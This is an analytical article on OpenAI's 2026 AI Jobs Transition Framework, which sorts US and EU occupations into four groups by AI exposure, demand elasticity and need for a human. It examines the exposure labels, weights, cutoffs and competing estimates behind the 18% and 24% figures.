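# OpenAI's April 2026 estimates that 18% of US jobs are at higher automation risk and 24% may see fewer workers

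## What OpenAI published in April 2026

The AI Jobs Transition Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2026, sorts US occupations by how artificial intelligence (AI) may change them in the near term. OpenAI applied it to 921 occupations and estimated that 18% of US jobs are in occupations at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24% are in occupations that may employ fewer people while still needing some, 12% are in occupations that could grow because of AI, and 46% are in occupations that will probably see less change for now. OpenAI says these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

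Alex Martin Richmond, a labor economist who joined OpenAI in December 2025, set out the framework in *The AI jobs transition framework* (2026), a report of about thirty pages. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist and a Duke University professor who worked on economic policy in the Biden administration, wrote the opening note. The two discussed AI and the labor market at an online panel on 15 April, and OpenAI posted the transcript as *Event Replay* (2026). The next day, the news site Axios published the first story on the report, *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). On 25 April, OpenAI added a short web page for general readers, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). In June, Richmond applied the method to Europe in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (2026), which repeats the American shares unchanged.

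These are the four groups, with a short name for each, OpenAI's label and the description in Richmond's summary of findings:

| Group | OpenAI's label | Share of US jobs | Richmond's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | Jobs at high automation risk | 18% | "at a relatively higher short-term automation risk" |
| Reorganizing group | Jobs that will reorganize | 24% | "may see declining employment as task composition shifts", with workers still "necessary for key tasks" |
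| Growing group | Jobs that grow with AI | 12% | "could grow because of AI", since a lower cost may mean more use, wider access or better output |
| Less-change group | Jobs with less immediate change | 46% | "likely to see less change in the short term" |

The labels can mislead without their descriptions. "High automation risk" suggests an absolute level of danger, but the description, "relatively higher", only compares these occupations with others. By June, Richmond had softened the label to "higher automation potential". Someone who reads only "jobs that will reorganize" could easily miss that OpenAI means jobs where employment may fall. Richmond gives the example of lawyers: clients and courts will still need them, but there may be fewer lawyers if each can handle much more work and lower fees do not attract many more clients.

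Axios put software developers in the growing group and teachers in the less-change group, but nine days later OpenAI's web page named both as "plausible examples" of jobs that will reorganize. Richmond's report lists software developers among the occupations whose customers respond most to a lower price, which fits the growing group better. The web page's examples are therefore probably illustrations for a general audience rather than entries from the sorted list. One sentence in the report also mistakenly gives the reorganizing group 25%, which would bring the total to 101%. The figure is 24% everywhere else.

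### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A *task* is one piece of work, such as scanning a supermarket customer's shopping, taking payment or helping someone whose card has failed. An *occupation*, such as cashier, is a kind of work made up of such tasks. A *job* is one employed person, so a shop with four cashiers has four jobs in one occupation. OpenAI's percentages are shares of jobs, but Richmond sorts occupations, so every cashier in the country is in the same group.

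Richmond, like many economists who study AI and work, takes lists of tasks from O*NET, a public database of occupations. The U.S. Department of Labor updates it through ongoing surveys of workers in each occupation, and occupation experts fill some of the gaps. According to its overview page, the database holds more than 19,000 task statements and 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of which have detailed data.

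*Exposure* measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. Richmond defines it as a share of working time. If tasks that AI could make much faster take up 70% of an occupation's hours, its exposure is 70%. Exposure doesn't depend on whether anyone in the occupation uses AI. In the same way, cashiers at a shop without self-service kiosks are as exposed to kiosks as cashiers at a shop that has them.

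Whether automating a task eliminates jobs depends on what the employer does afterwards. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses the checkout as a simple case of technology that eliminates jobs. A shop replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and keeps one employee to watch over them, so output per worker rises and employment falls. The same arithmetic applies to language models. The kiosks have automated one task, scanning, and the shop has cut three jobs. The occupation still exists in a changed form, since somebody has to deal with failed cards. If the shop had kept all four people and moved three of them to stocking shelves or serving customers, it would have automated the same task without cutting any jobs.

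Automation can also create tasks. At the April panel, Richmond described giving a data analysis to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and then having the new task of checking the result before sending it to Chatterji. Richmond thought it was harder than it looks to say whether Codex had automated the analysis, because even where AI seems to do a whole task, there is often a new human step around it.

The remaining term is *demand elasticity*, the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. It is normally negative, because people buy more when the price falls. If a 10% price cut leads customers to buy 15% more, the elasticity is −1.5. Suppose the kiosks let the supermarket cut its prices by 10%, but shoppers buy only 3% more because they need only so much food. The elasticity is then −0.3. One attendant can now serve as many customers as four used to,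 so the shop would need about four times as many customers before it needed four people at the tills again, and a 3% increase is far too small for that. Tawil argues that jobs are likely to disappear in this way where demand is more or less fixed.

Demand for some work can grow. In an interview with Axios, Chatterji gave the example of computer code. After the first AI coding tools appeared, people who had never programmed began to write code, though many had assumed the total amount written would stay the same. If enough people will pay for the extra output, an occupation can become more productive without shrinking.

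### The trouble with exposure rankings

Before the framework, most research on AI and jobs measured only exposure. Economists ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could handle, and the public tended to read the rankings as lists of jobs about to vanish. Daniel Rock of the Wharton School, who co-wrote the 2023 paper that supplies the exposure scores in Richmond's report, complained about this at OpenAI's panel. He said people often take exposure in a negative sense, but "we made no claims that that was a negative thing at all"; the scores marked tasks that might change.

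In 2025, readers also drew conclusions about job losses from a Microsoft paper that had warned against doing so. The researchers had compared conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot against the tasks of different occupations to find out where a chatbot might be useful. Microsoft's follow-up, *Applicability vs. job displacement*, repeated that the data did not show AI replacing any job, and added that a job is "far more than the collection of tasks" in it. Lists of tasks leave out the judgment and knowledge of context needed to do them well.

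The episode closest to OpenAI's report came in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder, had an AI model score American occupations for exposure from 0 to 10 and posted the chart. Jobs paying more than $100,000 a year averaged 6.7, and those paying less than $35,000 averaged 3.4. Many people online took the chart to mean that white-collar workers were doomed, as Ma (2026) reported in *An OpenAI cofounder 'vibe coded' an analysis*, and Karpathy soon deleted it, calling it "wildly misinterpreted". He explained that the model had scored how digital each job was, and that this had no bearing on the fate of the occupations, "which has to do with demand elasticity and a lot more" (Tangermann, *OpenAI Cofounder Deletes Controversial Analysis of Which Jobs Are Getting Steam Engined*).

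Richmond made nearly the same case a month later, writing in the report that exposure alone is "too blunt" to show where AI may affect jobs first. Court reporters rank in the top five on some exposure measures, but the law in most jurisdictions still requires a person to certify each transcript. A less exposed occupation can be at greater risk than its score suggests if AI can do its central tasks, nobody insists on a human, and customers do not want more of the product. Richmond therefore also asks whether cheaper work would bring in enough new demand and whether the work still needs a person. The misreading continued the day after the Axios story, when Kollmeyer, in *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, described the 18% as jobs at higher risk "of being eliminated".

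The timing was part of the reason. In late February, a speculative essay about AI wiping out white-collar work, published by the finance newsletter Citrini Research, helped set off a fall of more than 800 points in the Dow Jones index. A few days later, the payments company Block announced a 40% cut in staff. *The week the AI scare turned real and America realized maybe it isn't ready* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes both events. On 6 April, OpenAI released its own proposals for the economy, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which ranged from public wealth funds to shorter working weeks. Chatterji's note and Richmond's policy chapter both refer readers to it.

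### A map, and who drew it

OpenAI explains the groups consistently in the report, the web page and the European follow-up. "These categories are not job-loss forecasts," Richmond writes, and calls them a map of where pressure on the labor market may appear first. The report gives no probability that any job will be lost and does not define "short-term" in years, though its demand estimate looks two to three years ahead. Chatterji writes that the economists wanted to avoid both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. A small near-term number therefore does not rule out larger effects in the 2030s, and Richmond allows that AI could eventually make some work so cheap and abundant that employment falls even where demand is responsive.

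A map like this is meant to help governments decide which jobs need attention. For the high-risk group, Richmond recommends early-warning systems, retraining and help for workers who have to change occupations. For the reorganizing group, Richmond suggests staffing standards and professional guidance, reasoning that the work will still need people but perhaps not as many. The recommendations for the growing group are measures that widen access to the jobs and to the services they provide, and those for the less-change group are mainly for better measurement. OpenAI adds that even in the high-risk group, an employer would first have to redesign workflows, connect AI to existing systems, deal with errors and regulation, and find out whether automation is cheaper than its current staff.

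OpenAI has not always kept to its own careful wording. *AI at Work, Spring 2026* (2026), in its policy newsletter, matched the framework to a survey of 5,060 people and called all four groups "risk categories", including the one in which OpenAI expects demand for workers to rise. It also compared workers' worries with the "actual risk of job automation" in their occupations, which the framework can't establish because it only shows where pressure on jobs is possible.

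OpenAI also sells the technology whose effects it is describing. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, Goldman (2026) quotes Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, who said of the industrial policy paper that OpenAI is "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". Velasco did not think this was a reason to dismiss the paper, and it is not a reason to dismiss the framework either. OpenAI's interest could favor a low estimate, which might ease public anger over jobs, or a high one, which might help it sell automation to employers.

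Much of the evidence is OpenAI's own, which is a more practical problem. The exposure scores come from published research that anyone can examine, but OpenAI researchers helped write it. OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to assess demand and the need for a human worker, and the figures on actual use come from ChatGPT records that outsiders cannot inspect. Richmond left further details of the method and robustness tests to a planned technical appendix.

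## How the framework sorts 921 occupations

In the April report, Richmond shows the sorting as a flowchart of three yes-or-no questions. A "no" puts an occupation into one of the groups, and a "yes" moves it to the next question. Adding up the group sizes gives the share of jobs still unsorted after each question.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI be used extensively in the occupation? | Less-change group, 46% of jobs | 54% go on |
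| Does AI use likely reduce the number of workers needed? | Growing group, 12% | 42% go on |
| Could the work be done with much less human involvement? | Reorganizing group, 24% | High-risk group, 18% |

Each answer comes from a separate estimate. The exposure question uses the exposure score, with a cutoff shown in one chart as roughly 15 hours of AI-suited tasks in a 40-hour week. For the demand question, Richmond assumes that AI makes workers 10% more productive at such tasks, then subtracts the labor saved from the labor that extra demand would add. If the result, called the net employment effect, is negative, the answer is "yes". For the human question, GPT-5.4 classified each occupation by whether it needs a person for physical, regulatory or relational reasons.

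Richmond stresses that for many highly exposed jobs, redesign or growth is more likely than immediate automation. The totals support this, since the reorganizing and growing groups make up 36 of the 54 percentage points. But the reorganizing and high-risk groups make up 42 of the 54, so nearly four in five exposed jobs are in occupations where the estimates suggest a need for fewer workers.

### What separates the 18% from the 24%

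Reorganizing and high-risk occupations both get a "yes" on the demand question. Richmond defines the reorganizing group as one where demand "is not elastic enough to absorb the productivity gains". The reorganizing group (24% of jobs) differs from the high-risk group (18%) only in that its work needs a person.

Axios lists bookkeeping in the high-risk group, while Kollmeyer puts accountants in the reorganizing group. AI can do much of the work in both occupations, but Richmond counts accounting among the occupations where regulation, trust or liability may keep a worker at the center of the service.

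If GPT-5.4 misjudged whether an occupation needs a person, correcting the error would move jobs between the 18% and the 24% without changing the combined 42%. Errors about demand would change that total, because correcting them would move jobs into or out of the growing group.

The 42% counts everyone who works in these occupations, including workers employers would still need, so it is not an estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate. A "yes" on the demand question means only that the net effect is below zero, so an occupation at −0.6% gets the same answer as one at −3%. The 10% productivity gain is a standard test applied to every occupation, not Richmond's prediction of how much AI will speed up the work.

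On its April web page, OpenAI lists the human question before the demand question. The order doesn't change the final groups as long as both questions get an answer.

It is also unclear whether existing AI use for the tasks affects the sorting. Richmond includes it in a list in the main text but leaves it out of the flowchart, and presents ChatGPT usage as a check on the finished groups. But in a methods appendix, Richmond writes that observed exposure "defines the scale of possible change" and names it among the measures used in the sorting. If usage helped decide the groups, then finding more usage in the high-risk group would be partly circular. It probably didn't, because the European version sorts occupations in much the same way without any usage data.

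### Five occupations, step by step

For data-entry keyers, the answer to every question in the framework is "yes." OpenAI says this group's work is largely processing, checking or communicating standardized information, which AI can increasingly do. If data entry became cheaper, companies would probably not buy enough more of it to keep all the keyers busy. The work also requires no license and no physical or personal contact.

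Lawyers get the same answers as data-entry keyers on exposure and demand. AI can already draft contracts and summarize evidence, and lawyers' place in the reorganizing group implies a negative net effect. The two occupations differ on the human question because, as Richmond notes, regulation bars AI from doing many parts of a lawyer's job.

Plumbers get a "no" on exposure. AI may help them with scheduling and estimates, but it cannot repair a pipe. Richmond also gives plumbers as an example of physical human necessity, but this doesn't affect their group because the flowchart sorts them before it reaches the question about human necessity.

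Software developers and teachers are harder to place, because the published accounts disagree:

| Occupation | Axios | Kollmeyer | OpenAI's web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry keyers | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Lawyers | Not named | Reorganizing ("legal services") | Reorganizing |
| Software developers | Growing | Growing ("software engineering") | Reorganizing |
| Teachers | Less-change | Less-change ("education") | Reorganizing |
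| Plumbers | Not named | Less-change ("skilled trades") | Less-change |

The disagreement over developers is about demand, which Richmond rates as highly elastic. If cheaper software brings in enough new work, developers belong in the growing group, whether or not the work needs a human. They would belong in the reorganizing group only if the net effect were negative and the work strongly needed a human, and the April report gives little evidence of that need. Richmond says AI can now do two developer tasks with lower exposure scores, training users and meeting with management, in some formats. Richmond contrasts developers with the legal occupations, where regulation keeps people necessary.

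If that reading is right, weaker demand than Richmond estimated would move developers from the growing group directly into the high-risk group, rather than into the reorganizing group. Whether they fall in the most favorable group or the least favorable one would then depend on a single estimate of demand.

In the European version, Richmond found that neither the work of travel agents nor that of customer service representatives strictly needs a human. Demand for travel agents is elastic, so lower prices should expand their business. Demand for customer service is only unit elastic, meaning that a 10% price cut raises demand by about 10%, and Richmond concluded that this occupation faces "greater automation pressure".

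The disagreement about teachers is over exposure. Richmond estimates their demand elasticity at only −0.3 to −0.45, and a classroom needs a person in it, so teachers belong in the reorganizing group if they are above the exposure cutoff. If they are below it, they belong in the less-change group regardless of their elasticity or the need for a person. Richmond describes teachers as an exposed occupation that may stay human-led, which favors the web page's placement. But O*NET has many separate teaching occupations, and the cutoff could easily fall between them, so teachers may not all be in one group.

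Health care has a similar mismatch. OpenAI names "some health-care professionals" as examples of jobs that could grow, but Kollmeyer puts health care in the less-change group, and Richmond writes that health occupations tend to receive low elasticity estimates.

### Two definitions of the less-change group

The trouble with teachers may come partly from the two definitions of the less-change group. In the flowchart, the group includes only occupations where AI is not yet used extensively. In the text, Richmond defines it as occupations whose exposure, human necessity and elasticity do not yet "point clearly to one dominant near-term outcome". A highly exposed occupation with mixed signals could fit Richmond's written definition but not the flowchart's.

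The group averages fit the flowchart better. Exposed tasks take up 27% of working time in the less-change group and at least 67% in each of the others. In the European report, Richmond again uses an exposure cutoff to define the less-change group, although the introduction also cites human presence and regulation as reasons some of these jobs may change less.

Richmond warns that a job with only moderate exposure may still see disruption if the exposed tasks are central to it, the need for a person is flexible and demand does not grow. But the flowchart puts any job that misses the exposure cutoff in the less-change group, regardless of its demand or its need for a human. The 46% in that group could therefore include some of the jobs Richmond warns about.

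### Borderline cases and the European results

In some occupations, the extra demand almost makes up for the labor saved. If such an occupation has a strong need for a person, a small negative net effect puts it in the reorganizing group. If the need is weak, the American and European versions appear to treat it differently. In the American report, Richmond defines the high-risk group to include occupations with a weak need for a person and a demand offset that is "insufficient or ambiguous". In the June 2026 version for the EU, Richmond puts occupations with a weak need in the reorganizing group if the net effect is at least −0.5% but below 0%. An occupation with a weak need and a net effect of −0.3% could therefore be high-risk in the United States and reorganizing in Europe.

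Taken literally, the European rule would label an occupation with a weak need for a person high-risk if the net effect were zero, but not if there were a slight decline. This odd result is probably due to loose wording. An appendix to the same report leaves out the exception and divides these occupations by human necessity alone.

The European results came out close to the American ones:

| Group | United States | European Union |
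|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% | 14% |
| Reorganizing | 24% | 27% |
| Growing | 12% | 12% |
| Less-change | 46% | 47% |

Richmond started from 2,609 occupations in ESCO, the EU's classification, and left 136 unsorted because they had no exposure score. The shares are weighted by Eurostat employment figures for 2025. Richmond attributes the smaller high-risk group to Europe's mix of occupations. Compared with the US, a larger share of Europeans work in manufacturing, skilled trades, transport, care, education and public services, and a smaller share work in management, sales and business services that firms can deliver digitally. OpenAI's *Mapping Europe’s AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026), the web page that accompanied the report, also attributes the differences between EU countries to their mix of occupations.

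The mix of occupations surely matters, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern very well. The high-risk and reorganizing groups add up to 41% in Europe and 42% in the United States, so almost all of the difference is in how that total divides between them. More tradespeople and fewer managers should also mean a larger less-change group and a smaller growing group, but those shares hardly differ. Part of that similarity is by design. Richmond chose Europe's 50% exposure cutoff because it best preserved the American division between less and more exposed occupations.

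The country figures are another reason for doubt. The share of jobs in the less-change group ranges from 25% in Luxembourg to 59% in Romania, yet no EU member state reaches the American 18% for the high-risk group. Germany and Greece come closest, at about 17%. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden have the largest growing groups, but their high-risk shares are only 13%, 13% and 10%.

Richmond had European employment figures only for broad occupational groups and used American data to estimate the mix of occupations within each. Differences in occupational mix can therefore explain the gap only through differences in the broad groups' shares of employment. Using American data may not have distorted the totals much. When Richmond used detailed employment counts from Finland instead, the share of Finnish jobs in each of the framework's categories changed by at most 0.85 percentage points.

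The new rule for borderline cases is another possible cause of the four-point gap, along with the new exposure cutoff and Richmond's new estimates of demand and human necessity for Europe. The rule would help explain the gap because it moves jobs from the high-risk group to the reorganizing group. To account for the whole gap on its own, it would have to cover about 4% of European employment, or more than a fifth of the jobs that would otherwise have been high-risk. That is a lot for such a narrow band, but a few very large occupations would be enough.

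The rule's contribution to the gap could be anywhere from zero to the full four points. Richmond does not publish the band within which the American report treats a demand offset as ambiguous, and the American sorting may have had a similar exception in practice. One hint of such an exception is that Kollmeyer lists technical writers in the reorganizing group, although writing manuals usually requires no license, physical presence or close relationship with a client. Under the European rule, a slightly negative net effect would put them there, and could put software developers there too. But GPT-5.4 may instead have classified technical writers as accountable for the accuracy of what they write.

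### The missing technical appendix

A list of the 921 occupations with their answers would settle most of these questions, and the technical appendix that Richmond promised in April might too. As of late November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published either. The European report has appendices on method, but they mostly cover the adaptation to Europe.

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, July 2026) refers readers to the April report for the framework. It examined which tasks people bring to ChatGPT and found that 43.5% of messages about occupation-specific work concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. If that changes what employers ask of people, the task lists used to sort occupations will become less accurate.

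In October, OpenAI released more data with *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). The data cover 165 categories of work activity across nearly 100 countries and are useful for studying how people use ChatGPT, but they do not sort occupations. In late November, the introduction to the economics team's online hub, OpenAI's *Research and analysis*, mentioned neither the appendix nor an occupation list. This is weaker evidence, because the introduction does not name individual reports either.

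An outside researcher should be able to come close to the 54%, because the O*NET task lists, the exposure scores and official employment counts are all public. An exact match would require Richmond's estimates of how much time each task takes. But the 42% depends on a net employment effect for every occupation, which OpenAI has shown only as dots on a chart, with a few labels. The division into 24% and 18% depends on GPT-5.4's judgments about human necessity, and OpenAI has published only some examples of these.

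The model might not give the same answers if asked the same questions again. In the European report, Richmond writes that reproducing the results requires the exact prompts, model snapshot, run dates and other records, together with the results for each occupation. Without them, outsiders cannot count the jobs close to the zero line, apply the European rule to American occupations or find out which group teachers are in.

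## The first test: how much of the work AI could do

The framework's first test relies on task labels from 2023. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) judged which tasks in O*NET a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could speed up. Richmond reused their labels without rating the tasks again.

### The 2023 rubric

The raters imagined a worker of average skill doing a task with an LLM's help. A task counted as exposed if AI could cut the time it took by at least half with no loss of quality, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that an LLM had helped. Eloundou and colleagues called the threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose half because raters could easily understand it, and they set the threshold fairly high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

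| Label | Meaning | Example from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | An LLM cannot halve the time | Cleaning or repairing faulty equipment |
| E1 | An LLM alone can halve it | Translating a text |
| E2 | An LLM with additional software could halve it | Searching an organization's documents |
| E3 | An LLM with a system for handling images could cut it substantially | Reading text from scanned pages |

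Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 in all their analyses, so their figures for E2 include both.

AI may still need a person's help to complete an exposed task. Under the rubric, for example, prescribing allergy medication is classified as E2, although a person still has to make the final decision. Even in an occupation with 100% exposure, the work could still take up to half as much time as it does now.

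The raters also had to assume a much weaker model than today's. It handled only text, took in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarizing a long report or looking up a recent fact would have required additional software, so those tasks counted as E2.

The researchers rated the clearly physical activities themselves and gave most of the rest to annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. These annotators knew LLMs well, but they came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 separately rated every task, using slightly different instructions.

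People and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was directly exposed (E1) for 80.8% of tasks. But each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. The correlation between their answers was just 0.22, compared with 0.65 for whether a task was exposed at all, either directly or with software. Richmond uses this broader, more reliable distinction.

### From task labels to an occupation's score

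To turn labels into a score, researchers have to decide how much each task counts. Eloundou and colleagues gave the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. Richmond instead weights tasks by their estimated share of the occupation's workload. The score is then:

exposure = (hours on E1 tasks + *w* × hours on E2 tasks) ÷ total hours

The weight *w* sets how much credit a task gets if AI could speed it up only with additional software. Take an invented office assistant who works 40 hours a week:

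| Task | Label | Hours | Hours counted at *w* = 0 | At *w* = ½ | At *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing routine letters | E1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answering questions from company files | E2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Copying figures from scanned invoices | E3, counted as E2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Receiving visitors | E0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivering mail and supplies | E0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **8** | **17** | **26** |
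| **Exposure** | | | **20%** | **42.5%** | **65%** |

Eloundou and colleagues calculated all three versions, treating zero weight as a lower bound and full weight as an upper bound. They normally used half weight, reasoning that the extra software would require further investment. Richmond uses full weight, counting a task as exposed whether AI could speed it up directly or with additional tools.

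The framework's own averages are consistent with this. Richmond gives average exposures of 90.0% for the high-risk group, 72.4% for the growing group, 67.1% for the reorganizing group and 27.4% for the less-change group. Weighted by group size, they average about 54% of all working time, which happens to match the 54% of jobs that pass the first test. In the 2023 paper, the average occupation had an exposure of 55% at full weight and 34% at half weight with GPT-4's labels, and 46% and 30% with the human labels.

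Richmond does not specify in the appendices which set of labels the framework uses. The averages suggest that it uses GPT-4's. So does the top-five ranking Richmond cites for court reporters, who are in the top five in two of GPT-4's rankings but in none of the human ones.

### 5.5 million workers or 74.1 million

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a November study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured how much the weight matters. They counted US workers in occupations with an exposure above 50%, first with GPT-4's 2023 labels and then with new labels from 2026 models. The table gives the results in millions, with approximate shares of workers in brackets:

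| Weight on E2 | 2023 labels | 2026 labels | 2026 labels, adjusted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5 (4%) | 13.9 (11%) | 8.6 (7%) |
| Half | 36.2 (28%) | 39.0 (30%) | 30.1 (23%) |
| Full | 74.1 (57%) | 48.7 (37%) | 45.0 (34%) |

With the 2023 labels, raising the weight on software-dependent (E2) tasks from zero to full increases the number of exposed workers more than thirteenfold, with no change in AI or the jobs. GPT-4 labeled 41.4% of tasks E2 and only 13.5% E1, so most of the measured exposure depends on this weight. Mouchel and colleagues regard the right weight as a judgment about what the index is for, which cannot be settled with data.

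The 57% at full weight is close to the 54% of jobs that pass Richmond's first test. Mouchel and colleagues used May 2021 employment figures and their own estimates of task time, while Richmond's chart uses 2024 employment. Still, the similarity is another sign that Richmond counted E2 in full. With the same labels, but E2 at half weight and a 50% cutoff, only about half as many jobs would have passed.

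For the new labels, Mouchel and colleagues gave all 18,796 O*NET tasks to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They kept the four classes but updated the imagined AI system to one that can browse the web and use ordinary office software but can't access a company's internal systems. They compared four versions of the index. The models rated the tasks with or without added context, and the researchers combined the ratings with or without an adjustment toward observed use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The context consisted of news and research passages, facts about the workplace, and instructions to break each task into parts and label it by the part that takes the most time. Both 2026 columns in the table use ratings made with this context.

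Adding that context cut the number of workers the models put above 50% from 69.0 million to 39.0 million, at half weight and without the Claude adjustment. The researchers always added or removed the context as a whole, so the study can't show which part of it caused the drop.

At full weight, the two versions with context put 34% to 37% of workers above 50% exposure, compared with 57% under the 2023 labels. Most of the new models labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did, but they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2. If Richmond switched to these labels and kept a 50% cutoff, the exposed share would probably fall to somewhat more than a third of jobs. The high-risk and reorganizing groups together make up 42% of jobs, so at least one of them would have to shrink.

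Adjusting the index would reverse the ranking of some occupations. At half weight, court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

The study is stronger evidence that the count is unstable than that any one count, including its own, is correct. The seven models are much smaller than the frontier systems whose abilities they were judging, which may have made their ratings too cautious. Each model rated a task only once per version, and no outside group of people checked the labels. The passages came mostly from English-language business and technology news, which covers office work better than physical work. The adjusted version gave half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings.

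### Where the cutoff lies

The framework uses an occupation's score only to determine which side of a cutoff it falls on, and OpenAI has described the American cutoff in two ways. The caption of Richmond's chart puts it at roughly 15 hours of a 40-hour week, or 37.5%. The label on the line reads "Half-week cutoff", which would be 20 hours, or 50%. At half weight, the invented office assistant would pass a 15-hour cutoff but fail a 20-hour one.

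Richmond explains that Europe's 50% cutoff is "not a literal transfer" of the 15-hour line, because European data on task time are less complete and 15 hours is a larger share of a shorter working week. This explanation implies that the real American cutoff was 15 hours. But shorter weeks do not explain the move to 50%, since 15 hours is half of a 30-hour week, which is well below the usual full-time week in Europe.

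The MIT count supports the opposite conclusion. With the 2023 labels at full weight, 57% of workers are above a 50% cutoff, and a 37.5% cutoff would include more, so a cutoff of half the work week explains Richmond's 54% more easily. Alternatively, the two cutoffs may apply to different measures. The American chart shows the share of time that is "strongly AI-applicable", while the European cutoff applies to total theoretical exposure.

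Raising the cutoff can only move jobs out of the three exposed groups and into the less-change group. It would probably move more jobs out of the reorganizing group (24% of jobs) than out of the high-risk group (18%), because the reorganizing group's average exposure is 67%, much closer to the cutoff than the high-risk group's 90%.

The averages also limit how far the two figures could fall. Suppose the American cutoff is 37.5% and Richmond raised it to 50%. The high-risk group averages 90% and no occupation can score above 100%, so at most a fifth of the group's jobs could score below 50%. The 18% could therefore fall by at most 3.6 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, the 24% could fall by nearly 16. Both limits assume that every job staying in the group has an exposure of 100%, and the real drops would be much smaller.

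If the cutoff is 50% and Richmond lowered it to 37.5%, jobs would leave the less-change group and go on to the tests of demand and human necessity. Physical or face-to-face work probably fills much of the remaining time in many of these jobs, so those with a negative net employment effect would mostly join the 24%. Others could join the growing group. Changing the cutoff never moves a job directly between the 18% and the 24%.

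### What three years of progress do to the labels

In *AI Exposure Scores*, a Cohere Labs review, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 scores as fixed snapshots that researchers and policymakers keep using long after the technology has advanced. They estimate that frontier models now score about 26% higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It is hard to tell what that increase means for tasks at work.

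The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete shows the change more clearly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, this "time horizon" was about four minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so that set had become too easy for the best models.

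These are mostly software tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024, though possibly less for work whose results are harder to verify. A 27-hour horizon in programming therefore does not mean that AI can do three days of a social worker's job.

Much of this progress doesn't change Richmond's scores. Ordinary chatbots can now read long documents, search the web and interpret images, all of which counted as E2 or E3 in 2023, but Richmond already gives those labels full weight. An occupation's score would rise only if AI could now speed up tasks that the raters had labelled E0. It probably can speed up some of them, since E0 included any task that needed a high degree of human interaction, and Richmond's examples of training and meetings suggest that AI can now do some of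 these. The 54% may therefore be too low, although the MIT re-estimates suggest that it could also be too high.

Applying the old rubric with newer models doesn't produce a consistent estimate. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yin and colleagues used ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to apply it. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The three models are of similar age, so progress since 2023 cannot explain the spread. Their estimates differed most for supervisors and for occupations that combine mental and physical work.

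Newer models can agree closely under a different rubric. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how far AI could learn each task through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Three models gave average scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 for the same set of occupations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the 2023 half-weight scores, but only 0.38 to 0.43 after physical tasks were screened out. Part of this drop is expected because removing physical tasks leaves less variation to match. Still, it suggests that the 2023 labels separate physical work from office work better than they rank different kinds of office work. The ranking matters less for a test with a single cutoff, except for occupations near that cutoff.

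### The bottleneck objection

The sum treats each task as separate from the others, and new labels would not fix that problem. Eloundou and colleagues noted that some tasks depend on earlier ones. They wrote that if a list of tasks is a poor description of how people work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". Richmond calls this simplification a critical limitation of the framework and links to two 2026 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

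*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. Imas gives the example of a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others.

Suppose a consultant has ten hours for an analysis and a presentation, and the quality of each rises steadily from 0 with no time to 1 with ten hours. If the consultant spends five hours on each, multiplying the two qualities gives a result of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If AI does the analysis at the same quality of 0.5, the consultant can spend all ten hours on the presentation, and the result doubles to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An exposure score would show only that half the consultant's time was exposed. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers'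 income can rise when machines take over part of a job, and that indices that simply add up tasks overstate displacement.

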